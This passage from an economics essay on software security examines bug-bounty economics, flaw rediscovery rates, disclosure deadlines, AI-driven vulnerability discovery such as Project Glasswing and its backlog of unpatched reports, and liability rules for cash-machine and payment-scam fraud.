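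His argument is weaker for software that updates itself, because most users are protected soon after the patch comes out. Some flaws also stay secret for much longer than a month. The exploits in Ablon and Bogart's study had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before outsiders discovered the flaws behind them.

Rescorla also doubted that fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer to find. In the standard model he used, people discover flaws at a rate of

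Nbe^(−bt)

where N is the total number of flaws, b measures how quickly searchers find them, and t is the time since release. The rate falls as the supply runs down. But Rescorla's data didn't rule out a constant rate, which would mean that the supply was practically endless and that two people would seldom find the same flaw.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the code at the start of that period. Developers fixed 51 of those old flaws in roughly the first three years and 21 in the last three. The statistical evidence for a decline was strong, but the decline was slow, as the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. In the model above, a program with 100 flaws and a median lifetime of 2.6 years would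 yield about 23 discoveries in its first year and 8 in its fifth.

The number of reports also depends on how hard people look, which Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure. But a longer follow-up supports their finding. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 263 flaws in OpenBSD up to 2020 and 1,630 in the Firefox browser. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, although newer programmers didn't necessarily write safer code. Defenders can therefore reduce the number of old flaws in a well-maintained program, but they have to keep searching the new code.

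### How often two people find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the chance that a second party independently finds a flaw someone already knows about within a stated period. If the second party is an attacker, this is the p in Rescorla's formula. The two best-known estimates, both from 2017, appear to differ widely.

Ablon and Bogart obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits from a private group of researchers. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead counted how often two parties reported the same serious flaw to a software maker. The overall rate was 12.7%, but it varied widely between programs.

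| Software | Serious flaws studied | Flaws with more than one finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The OpenSSL rate is almost certainly too low. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project credits only one in its records.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different flaws. The private group wanted flaws it could use in attacks, and probably used different methods to find them from people who report to software makers. Herr and colleagues included many flaws that were easier to find. Figures they got from the bounty company Bugcrowd suggest that the mix of flaws affects the estimate. Bugcrowd's researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those in the next tier.

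The studies also measured different things. Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% is the share of a stockpile that became public in the median year, and a stockpile includes exploits that have stayed secret for years. Outsiders were more likely to discover the flaws behind new exploits. In an appendix table that tracks 127 exploits from the day the group found each flaw, outsiders discovered 26 of the flaws, or about 20%, within the first year. In the second year, they discovered 10 of the 96 still tracked.

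A software maker deciding whether to buy a new report should therefore give more weight to the 20% than to the 5.7%. The first-year figure is also close to the rate Herr and colleagues found for Android, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. For a newly discovered flaw in the patient-record program, $400,000 is probably a better estimate of the benefit than $114,000.

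Neither study could count criminals who found a flaw and told nobody. Herr and colleagues could usually observe a second discovery only until the patch came out, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. This makes their rates too low. But some second discoveries may not have been fully independent, because the finder followed another researcher's work to the same part of a program.

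The estimates matter to governments too, because keeping a flaw secret leaves their own citizens exposed. The US government has a formal process, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether to keep a flaw or report it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautioned that the rate at which secret flaws become public doesn't quite address the main concern of critics of government secrecy. A low rediscovery rate also doesn't protect against theft. Tools leaked from the US National Security Agency included an exploit for a flaw that made the destructive WannaCry worm possible.

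### Who benefits and who pays

The maker of the patient-record program pays the bounty, but hospitals and patients get most of the benefit. Suppose the maker would bear $40,000 of the $2 million in damage, through lost customers and an emergency repair.

| Yearly chance that an attacker finds the flaw | One year's benefit to hospitals and patients | One year's benefit to the maker |
|---|---|---|
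| 5.7% | $111,720 | $2,280 |
| 20% | $392,000 | $8,000 |

Even at the higher rate, a maker considering only its own interests over the next year would offer less than $8,000. By Ablon and Bogart's figures, a month's search by an expert costs about $17,000, so the search wouldn't happen, even though its total value to everyone would be many times its cost.

A criminal who expects to earn $50,000 from the flaw could offer the finder nearly that much. If the finder is willing to sell to criminals, an attack is likely unless somebody else buys the flaw, whatever the rediscovery rate. Outbidding the criminal could prevent most of the $2 million in damage, but the maker would lose money if it paid $50,000 to avoid a $40,000 loss.

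The maker's own staff might also have found the flaw, so *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) values a report by the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before staff could patch it. If staff would have fixed it six months later, the report prevents only six months of risk, and the $400,000 benefit falls to about $200,000. The study applies this idea to Firefox and Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and concludes that finding and patching flaws clearly helps because the remaining flaws are harder for attackers to find.

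Flaws can also be sold to a broker instead of the software's maker. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compared a paying broker such as iDefense with a public center that took reports from volunteers and warned everyone. In its model, the market did worse when well-meaning people would have reported flaws for free. A broker with a monopoly also always had an incentive to misuse what it knew, which almost always left society worse off, because a company that sells warnings can gain customers if those who don't subscribe have something to fear.

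In the model, the arrangement that always did better was a publicly funded buyer. It could count all $400,000 of the benefit when deciding what to pay for the patient-record flaw, instead of the maker's $8,000. A real agency, though, would need to judge reports well. If the same government also wanted flaws for spying, finders would have to trust it to pass their reports on.

### Cheaper searches and shared models

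AI changes the economics of bug bounties by making flaws cheaper to find. In 2017, the average bounty was a few hundred dollars, too little to pay an expert for a month's work, so bounties mainly bought flaws that people could find quickly. Theori's AI tool found Copy Fail in about an hour. If a search costs $200 and one in five succeeds, each flaw costs $1,000 to find on average, and a $2,000 bounty is enough to attract people.

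A bounty also attracts people who run the same models. Suppose a software maker offers $2,000 to the first person who reports a flaw, and 20 people find it with the same model. Each can expect $100, less than the cost of one search, and the maker has to read 20 reports about one flaw. It would do better to run that model itself before releasing its software and save its bounties for flaws the model misses.

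Attackers can use the same models, so the rediscovery rate may be much higher now than in 2017. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered even when both finders used the same tool, reasoning that attackers are more likely to get a tool that is widely available. If AI raised the chance of an attacker finding the patient-record flaw within a year to 60%, the benefit of fixing it would be $1.2 million for that year. Rescorla's objection would then be much weaker, because an undisclosed flaw would no longer stay secret for long.

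Faster rediscovery also makes an exploit a worse investment for anyone who wants to keep it secret. The 6.9-year life expectancy in Ablon and Bogart's study corresponds to a steady discovery rate of about 14.5% of the remaining exploits per year. If AI made outsiders find them five times as fast, the average life would fall to 1.4 years. A government that paid $100,000 for an exploit would then pay about $72,000 per year of use instead of $14,500. But Herr and colleagues suggested that faster rediscovery might make working exploits scarcer and therefore more valuable, so the price of those that remain could rise.

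These gains for defenders depend on somebody using AI to find and report flaws in the software. If attackers are the only ones searching an obscure hospital program for flaws, AI makes the flaws easier to exploit without making anyone more likely to fix them.

### The end of curl's bounty

AI has also made it almost effortless to write a report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The best-documented result is the end of the bug bounty at curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, started the bounty in April 2019 with the bounty company HackerOne. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that it would stop on January 31 and called the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

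In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that the prospect of a reward created "too strong incentives" to invent flaws, and that the resulting reports overloaded the team. The project also stopped helping researchers get rewards for curl flaws from anyone else.

Stenberg had tried milder remedies first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

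Sending bad bug reports can be profitable even if they almost never succeed. If a made-up report takes a minute to produce and has a 1% chance of winning $1,000, it earns $10 on average. A volunteer who spends an hour checking each of 100 such reports loses 100 hours. Bounty programs used to rely on the effort of writing a convincing report to deter most people from sending fake ones, and AI removed that effort.

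But Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that collects coverage of the decision. Even if he could have enforced a ban on AI, it would have excluded those reports too.

A refundable deposit would be better targeted. If reporters put down $50 and lost it when a report proved false, someone sending a made-up report would lose about $40 on average, while someone with an 80% chance of being right would still gain about $790 on average. A deposit would also discourage honest beginners, and some researchers couldn't afford to send many reports at once.

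A project could also accept only reports that include a small program demonstrating the flaw, which it could run automatically in an isolated environment. Current AI can often write these programs, so the requirement would now add little work for a serious researcher. It wouldn't suit every kind of flaw, and a person would still have to confirm that a crash was a security problem. The programs would also be more useful to criminals than written reports if someone stole them.

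Open-source projects may also need bounties less than before. In May, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic had offered such projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as part of Project Glasswing. A project that can search its own code doesn't have to pay strangers to do it, though its maintainers still have to deal with every real flaw the search finds.

### Where bounties work

The first half of premise 5 is most plausible for products like Chrome. Google can afford to pay for reports, has staff to check them, and searches the code with its own automated tools. Many outsiders also look for flaws in the browser. A study that Herr and colleagues cite found that by 2012, outsiders were reporting more of Chrome's critical flaws than Google's staff were.

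A bounty can't get a flaw fixed if nobody will write the patch. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that the maker no longer updates. If a bounty led someone to find an immortal flaw in an old hospital scanner, the hospital might disconnect the scanner, but the flaw would remain. Some flaws also remain after a nearby flaw is repaired. Of 24 exploits in Ablon and Bogart's study that used flaws very close to ones already public, nine still worked when the study ended. A maker that pays for one flaw should therefore search the surrounding code for similar ones, and AI makes that search cheaper.

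Bounties are also rare for mistakes in how an organization has set up its own network. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose extending bounties beyond technology companies, which could help fill this gap. A hospital that paid for such reports would keep more of the benefit than a software maker does, because the reports would protect its own network. But the number of bad reports overwhelmed even curl's developers, who know their program well, and a hospital with two technicians would struggle more. A government could pay one team to check reports for hundreds of hospitals and send each hospital only the valid ones.

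## Getting flaws fixed: disclosure, patching and unpaid maintainers

Premise 5 of the market argument requires defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. The person who finds a flaw usually can't fix it alone, because the software's maker or maintainer has to write a patch and then every user has to install it. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than writing or installing patches.

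### The 90-day deadline

Most researchers follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and publishing the details only after a patch appears or a deadline passes. The usual deadline is 90 days. If a researcher reports a flaw in a hospital's patient-record program on March 1 and the maker does nothing, she publishes the details on May 30. If the maker releases a patch in early April, she typically waits about another 45 days so that hospitals can install it. Practice often departs from this pattern, and *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that details may come out before the patch, for example through a project's public list of known problems.

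The disclosure deadline exists because makers have less reason to hurry than their customers do. Once a flaw is public, customers can complain or switch to a competitor, which gives the maker more reason to fix it quickly. But criminals also learn where to look, and if the maker has missed the deadline, customers such as hospitals have no patch to install.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, estimated how much disclosure pushes vendors to patch, using records from CERT/CC, a center that passes researchers' reports on to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly when CERT/CC had not handled the flaw, so a trusted go-between may also speed up patching.

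The effect of disclosure is hard to isolate because researchers choose which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016) reanalyzed data from 2001 to 2003 released by Arora and his colleagues. In the raw data, public flaws took longer to patch than secret ones, perhaps because researchers reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch, but this looks doubtful. Its statistical model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive figure for private reports would normally mean that vendors patched them sooner. The model also fitted the data poorly, so it neither confirms nor overturns the original finding.

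Disclosure also affects attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2007), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied how the number of attacks on a flaw changed as it became public and as a patch came out. When a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks jumped, apparently because attackers learned from the patch what to exploit, and then gradually declined.

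AI has made it much easier to work out a flaw from its patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to withhold details for up to 30 days after a patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team has dropped this delay because attackers can now find the flaw from the patch almost at once. The team will instead publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, which is 90 now and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

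Anthropic is moving to shorter deadlines. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), makers will have 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. The company says different searchers increasingly find the same flaws, which makes long secrecy less useful, but it doesn't say how often this happens. Unlike Project Zero, it will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. That wait helps only against attackers who can't work out those details from the patch, and capable models reduce the number of such attackers.

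Vendors told Project Zero that an abrupt change could expose their users to flaws with no patch. They also warned that staff might fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a worse one that had none, and that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. These objections persuaded Project Zero to shorten its limit in stages. Anthropic plans to negotiate separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as programs that run critical infrastructure.

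### Counting Glasswing's fixes

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws with its Mythos models, provides the most detailed public record of what happens after a flaw is found. Anthropic itself scans open-source software, has outside security firms check some of the results, and sends reports to maintainers. The May figures below come from Anthropic (2026), except for the number of projects, which comes from a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) that quoted the same page. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

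| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. But the number without a patch roughly tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month and maintainers patched about 100.

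VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, drew a harsher conclusion. Its review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was 15 more than in September, and Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates over the same period. The review also counted 4,866 other flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

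Anthropic published both figures, 217 and 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The 217 includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The larger figure is therefore the better measure of repair, but it may still be too low because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In May, Anthropic was using Claude to look for these unannounced fixes.

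Both ratios also count a report sent yesterday the same as one sent in April. VulnCheck's September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found that the ledger listed 2,096 flaws as reported and another 202 as fixed. If the ledger was up to date, more than half of November's 5,087 reports were less than two months old, so their 90 days had not run out. A better measure would follow all the flaws reported in one month and record how many had patches 90 days later.

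Severity matters at least as much. By May, reviewers had checked some of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of that severity. Maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%, compared with only about 2% of the less serious ones. They seem to have been fixing the dangerous flaws first, as maintainers with too little time should.

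The reviewers' 94.2% confirmation rate also requires careful interpretation, because it covers only 17% of the candidates and includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, 3,225 had not gone through an outside firm.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand". He found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. So few flaws had been patched partly because most of the reports were only weeks old.

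Anthropic's ledger only partly addresses his complaint about trust. For each flaw, it shows a code that Anthropic computed from the details. When the company publishes those details, anyone can recompute the code to check that nobody has changed them. Until then, the code can't show whether a secret flaw is real or dangerous.

The public record also covers only open-source software. Companies in the program can find and fix flaws in their own products without telling anyone. Their disclosures suggest much faster repair. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Security, a tool based on a weaker model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

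### Too many good reports

Those volunteers were already short of time. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Reporting them all at once would have started the 90-day disclosure period for flaws that maintainers did not have time to fix, but holding them back left users exposed to anyone else who found them.

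Better filtering could reduce the false reports that led curl to end its bug bounty, but accurate reports are harder to deal with because each one describes a flaw that needs fixing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. The number of people able to check the results and fix the flaws has not grown as much.

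Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports straight from the model to projects that ask for them. This saves Anthropic the work of reviewing the reports but passes it to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws, so it does little for those that have fallen behind.

The service's results at curl were disappointing. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and rating six as minor flaws. Five earlier findings that Anthropic's model had labeled confirmed took hours to check and produced one minor flaw. Curl is an unusually well-examined program, so other projects may get more from the service.

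### Why repair is underpaid

A patch for an open-source program is a public good, so each company that uses the program has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. Finding flaws is also better rewarded than fixing them. A security company that discovers a flaw that becomes famous gets publicity for its products, while the maintainer who repairs it receives at most thanks.

A report also takes less work to produce than to act on. An AI search may cost a few dollars, but a maintainer can spend days checking the result, writing a patch and making sure that it doesn't break other programs, and the sender doesn't pay for that time. Handling even an accurate report can therefore be a poor use of a volunteer's week if it concerns a minor flaw and delays work on a serious one.

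Some maintainers are paid. Large technology companies employ many of the people who write Linux, because their own businesses run on it. Foundations also collect money from companies and governments, including through Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort and process reports. Funders tend to support programs they know they depend on, and they can easily overlook a small component inside hundreds of other programs.

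Companies gave more in 2026. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic promised another $4 million in donations when it launched Glasswing in April. The combined $16.5 million would pay about 80 experienced programmers $200,000 each for a year, or one programmer for every eight of the 680 projects that received Glasswing reports. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security is larger, but it consists of credits for using AI models, which don't give maintainers an income.

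More competition might not speed up repairs, even among companies that have staff to make them. In *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us* (2019), Jo modeled how competition affects the patching of software that people get for free, and tested the model on web browsers. She found that vendors responded better to flaws as the market became more concentrated. This may be because a browser maker with most of the users gains more from protecting them. The result comes from a single market, so it can't establish a general rule.

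### How a backlog grows

Suppose a group of projects receives valid reports of 500 flaws a month and its maintainers can fix 200. After a year, 3,600 flaws remain unfixed. The table shows how this number changes under other assumptions.

| | Reports a month | Fixes a month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 200 | 3,600 |
| Maintainers double their output | 500 | 400 | 1,200 |
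| Reports double as well | 1,000 | 400 | 7,200 |
| Searchers run short of flaws | 500, falling by 10% each month | 200 | About 1,190 |

Doubling the number of fixes cuts the backlog by two-thirds, but the backlog still grows unless maintainers can fix 500 flaws a month. In the last row, the hopeful case, the supply of flaws runs down, so the backlog peaks at about 1,260 in the ninth month and then shrinks without any extra maintainers. The supply would run down sooner in a stable program than in one whose developers keep adding code.

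In the starting case, if maintainers handle reports in order, a report that arrives after two months joins a queue of 600 and waits three months for a fix. Maintainers therefore miss a 90-day deadline for every later report. They would miss a 30-day deadline for reports that arrive after the first 20 days. A shorter deadline can make a company assign more programmers to security, but a volunteer project may have none to assign. If the flaw is then published before it is fixed, attackers get the details while users have no patch.

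Under its new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic offers 14 more days to maintainers who are making progress, includes a suggested patch where possible, and promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large number of reports. But it is also telling maintainers with overdue reports of serious flaws that it will publish those reports after another 30 days. The number of these flaws still unpatched by then will be a good test of whether pressure works on maintainers who lack time rather than motivation.

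A backlog does less harm if it contains only minor flaws. If 100 of the 500 monthly reports are serious and maintainers fix those first, no serious flaw waits long, even though the backlog grows by 300 a month. This depends on accurate severity ratings. Cornelißen cites an analysis quoted by VulnCheck in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that high. If half of the 500 reports were serious, 200 fixes a month would not cover even the serious ones.

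Since October 26, curl has also reduced its workload by accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public entries on its list of known problems. Maintainers no longer have to handle these flaws in secret, and anyone can help fix them. The policy also reveals each reported flaw to attackers immediately, which is a reasonable trade if most are harmless.

### Machines that write patches

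Kapoor and Narayanan have reason to expect defenders to adapt, since defenders adapted to fuzzers and other automated bug-finding tools in the past. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that organizations working on defense largely paid for those tools. That past success was therefore partly due to funding, and it would support expecting a similar outcome now if the same organizations also paid for repairs.

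AI can do some of that repair work. DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the flaws that organizers had planted in real open-source programs and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Two months later, Google DeepMind reported that its patching agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Human researchers checked each fix before submitting it. Such work seems to have become much faster by May 2026, judging by the 2,100 patches that Anthropic's business customers made in three weeks.

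Besides writing the patch, maintainers have to confirm the flaw, review the change and test it with other software. Suppose a fix takes ten hours, four for writing the patch and six for these checks. If AI did all the writing, the maintainers in the starting case could fix about 333 flaws a month instead of 200, and the backlog after a year would be 2,000 instead of 3,600. To keep up with 500 reports a month, they could spend only four hours on each fix, so AI would also have to do a third of the checking.

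Maintainers have good reason to be slow to hand that over. Copy Fail came from a change meant to improve Linux's encryption code, and programmers overlooked the flaw for almost nine years. A hurried patch can break the programs that depend on a component or introduce a new flaw. Automated tests reduce the danger, but small projects often have few, and someone has to write those too.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Krebs on Security, 2026). The company credited language models for the volume. It could fix so many because it employs the people who write the code and earns money from the products they repair. That money doesn't pay for repairs to an obscure component that a volunteer maintains, unless Microsoft uses it.

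### Which flaws attackers use

Most of the backlog may not matter. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported that the public catalog of vulnerabilities had gained more than 100,000 entries by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. But attackers were known to have exploited only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, about the same share as before. Glasswing's discoveries look even less dangerous, since VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 it could trace to Anthropic.

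Attackers seem to be exploiting about twice as many flaws as a year ago because the total has grown, even though the typical flaw is no more likely to be exploited. If they exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that is 1,400, while the same share of the fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025 would have been under 700. Losses may not have doubled, because some flaws affect millions of computers and others only a few.

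The percentage is also a minimum, since it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Attackers may use recently recorded flaws later, and the count of two Glasswing flaws excludes any that outsiders have found but that remain secret. But a low rate may partly reflect successful defense, because attackers have little use for a flaw that everyone has already patched.

The figure is useful to a hospital only if the hospital can tell which flaws are dangerous. Suppose 2,000 of the year's flaws affect its software and attackers will use 28 of them. A perfect forecast would let its two technicians ignore the other 1,972. A more realistic tool might flag 200 flaws, including 22 of the 28, which would cut the work by nine-tenths but miss six. Public information to guide this choice is decreasing. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, says the US standards agency reclassified about 29,000 backlogged catalog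 entries as "Not Scheduled", which leaves them without the added details that many organizations use to set priorities.

### From a patch to a protected computer

Many organizations are slow to install patches. Resilient Cyber cites a 2026 industry report, the DBIR, which found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a list of flaws attackers were known to be using. The median time to fix them was 43 days. If that median covers only the flaws that organizations eventually fixed, the usual exposure was longer.

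The median time to exploit a flaw fell from 771 days in 2018 to about four hours by 2024, according to research by Sergej Epp cited in the same newsletter. This figure covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. It may also include some that attackers used before anyone published them, which no hospital could have patched in time. Even so, an organization that schedules its repairs over weeks can't assume that attackers will also need weeks.

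Suppose a hospital takes 43 days to install a patch. When attackers needed 30 days to build an exploit, the hospital was exposed for 13 days. If they now need one day, halving its installation time to about 21 days would still leave it exposed for 20. To get back to 13, it would have to install each patch within 14 days.

Attacks on patient-record software in November 2026 show how little time users can have to patch flaws after they are disclosed. OpenEMR is a free, open-source program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that VulnCheck published a large group of flaws in the program on November 8 and put deliberately vulnerable decoy copies online in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, in which intruders stole database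 passwords and installed software that would let them return.

These attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so there may have been very few attackers. The decoys also don't measure how many real clinics were broken into. The attackers used only six of the more than 100 OpenEMR flaws made public that month, along with two older ones. But a clinic with any of those six still unpatched would have had to act within a day of publication to be sure of staying ahead of the attackers.

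VulnCheck, a private company, warned defenders sooner than the US government did. Its paying customers received information for detecting the attacks as soon as the flaws were public. It also added all eight exploited flaws to a free list, while the government's list still had no OpenEMR flaws on December 4. But a small practice that chose a free program to save money is unlikely to be a VulnCheck customer, and it may have nobody who reads such lists.

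Silvanovich urges software makers to shorten the delay before users install a patch, or to protect users in other ways while they work on one. A maker could, for example, temporarily switch off the vulnerable feature. A company that runs OpenEMR on its own servers for 300 practices could do this for all of them in one evening. A practice that runs the program on its own computer has to notice the warning, find someone who can install the update, and choose a time when no doctor needs the records.

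## Who bears the loss: liability, fraud rules and insurance

Premise 6 of the market argument is that when defense fails, losses correct the market before the harm becomes irreversible. A loss is most likely to change a company's behavior if the company must pay for it. When intruders steal patients' records, liability law can shift some of the loss from the patients to the medical practice, the software's maker or someone else who could have prevented the theft.

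### When making someone pay improves defense

Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* gives the standard legal principle that liability should fall on the party that can best manage the risk. The criminal deserves to bear the loss but often lives in a country that won't extradite, so the law has to choose among other people who were careless or merely unlucky.

Suppose a flaw in patient-record software has a 20% chance of causing $5 million in damage, and the software's maker could prevent that damage for $300,000.

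| What the law makes the maker pay | Expected payment | Does prevention pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | No |
| All the damage | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| All the damage, but victims can prove the cause only a quarter of the time | $250,000 | No |
| All the damage, but the maker goes bankrupt after paying $1 million | $200,000 | No |

Liability should be most likely to improve defense against payment fraud, where the problems of proof and bankruptcy are largely absent. Every transfer leaves a record, most banks can afford to pay, and a refund repairs most of the financial harm.

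### American and British cash machines

In an early American case, a customer said she had not made a withdrawal, and bank experts said she must have. The court believed the customer. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating (Anderson 1993, *Why Cryptosystems Fail*). British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. They told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

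False claims under the American rule cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, and the rule encouraged banks to adopt encryption and cameras. In 2001, Anderson wrote that American banks spent less on security than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers had to prove the bank wrong, yet suffered much less fraud. Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* that this puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. British banks had become careless because the law protected them.

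Denying complaints also kept the banks from detecting thefts by their own staff. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card for a customer's account and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe the customer, and discovered the thief only because he confessed. Thefts by bank staff usually took place at machines near the victim's home. English bankers argued that a real computer problem would produce withdrawals all over the country, so they took the local pattern as evidence that customers had been negligent and became more confident in their systems.

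Some customers lost more than money. In 1985, a teenage girl accused of stealing £40 from her father pleaded guilty on the advice of lawyers who thought she had no defense. It later turned out that the bank had made a clerical error.

Anderson collected much of this evidence as an expert for customers suing the banks, and he compared only a few countries, which differed in more than their liability rules. Italy, for example, had the worst card forgery, which he attributed partly to offline cash machines, which let criminals use several copies of one card at the same time. The British case still fits premise 6 in one respect, since epidemics of fraud eventually ended the banks' complacency, but only after customers had paid for years of mistakes.

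### Britain's refund rule

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder whose bill is due. Nobody steals a password, and the bank does what its customer asks. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of these scams. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) wrote this rule and commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to assess its first year.

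The victim's bank normally has five business days to refund up to £85,000 per claim. It can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care, unless they were vulnerable. The bank that received the money then pays half of the refund. If a victim sends £10,000, each bank loses about £5,000. Before the rule, the receiving bank generally paid nothing, even though it held the account the criminal used and could monitor the money passing through it.

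| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amount lost to scams per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with the last nine months of 2023. As a share of all money sent, losses fell by 36%. By the definition of keeping pace used here, defenders of this one payment system moved ahead in a year when scammers' AI tools were improving.

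Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year because of the rule, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud. Their total refunds didn't change, since they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount. After this extra spending, the estimated net benefit was £17 million to £29 million a year.

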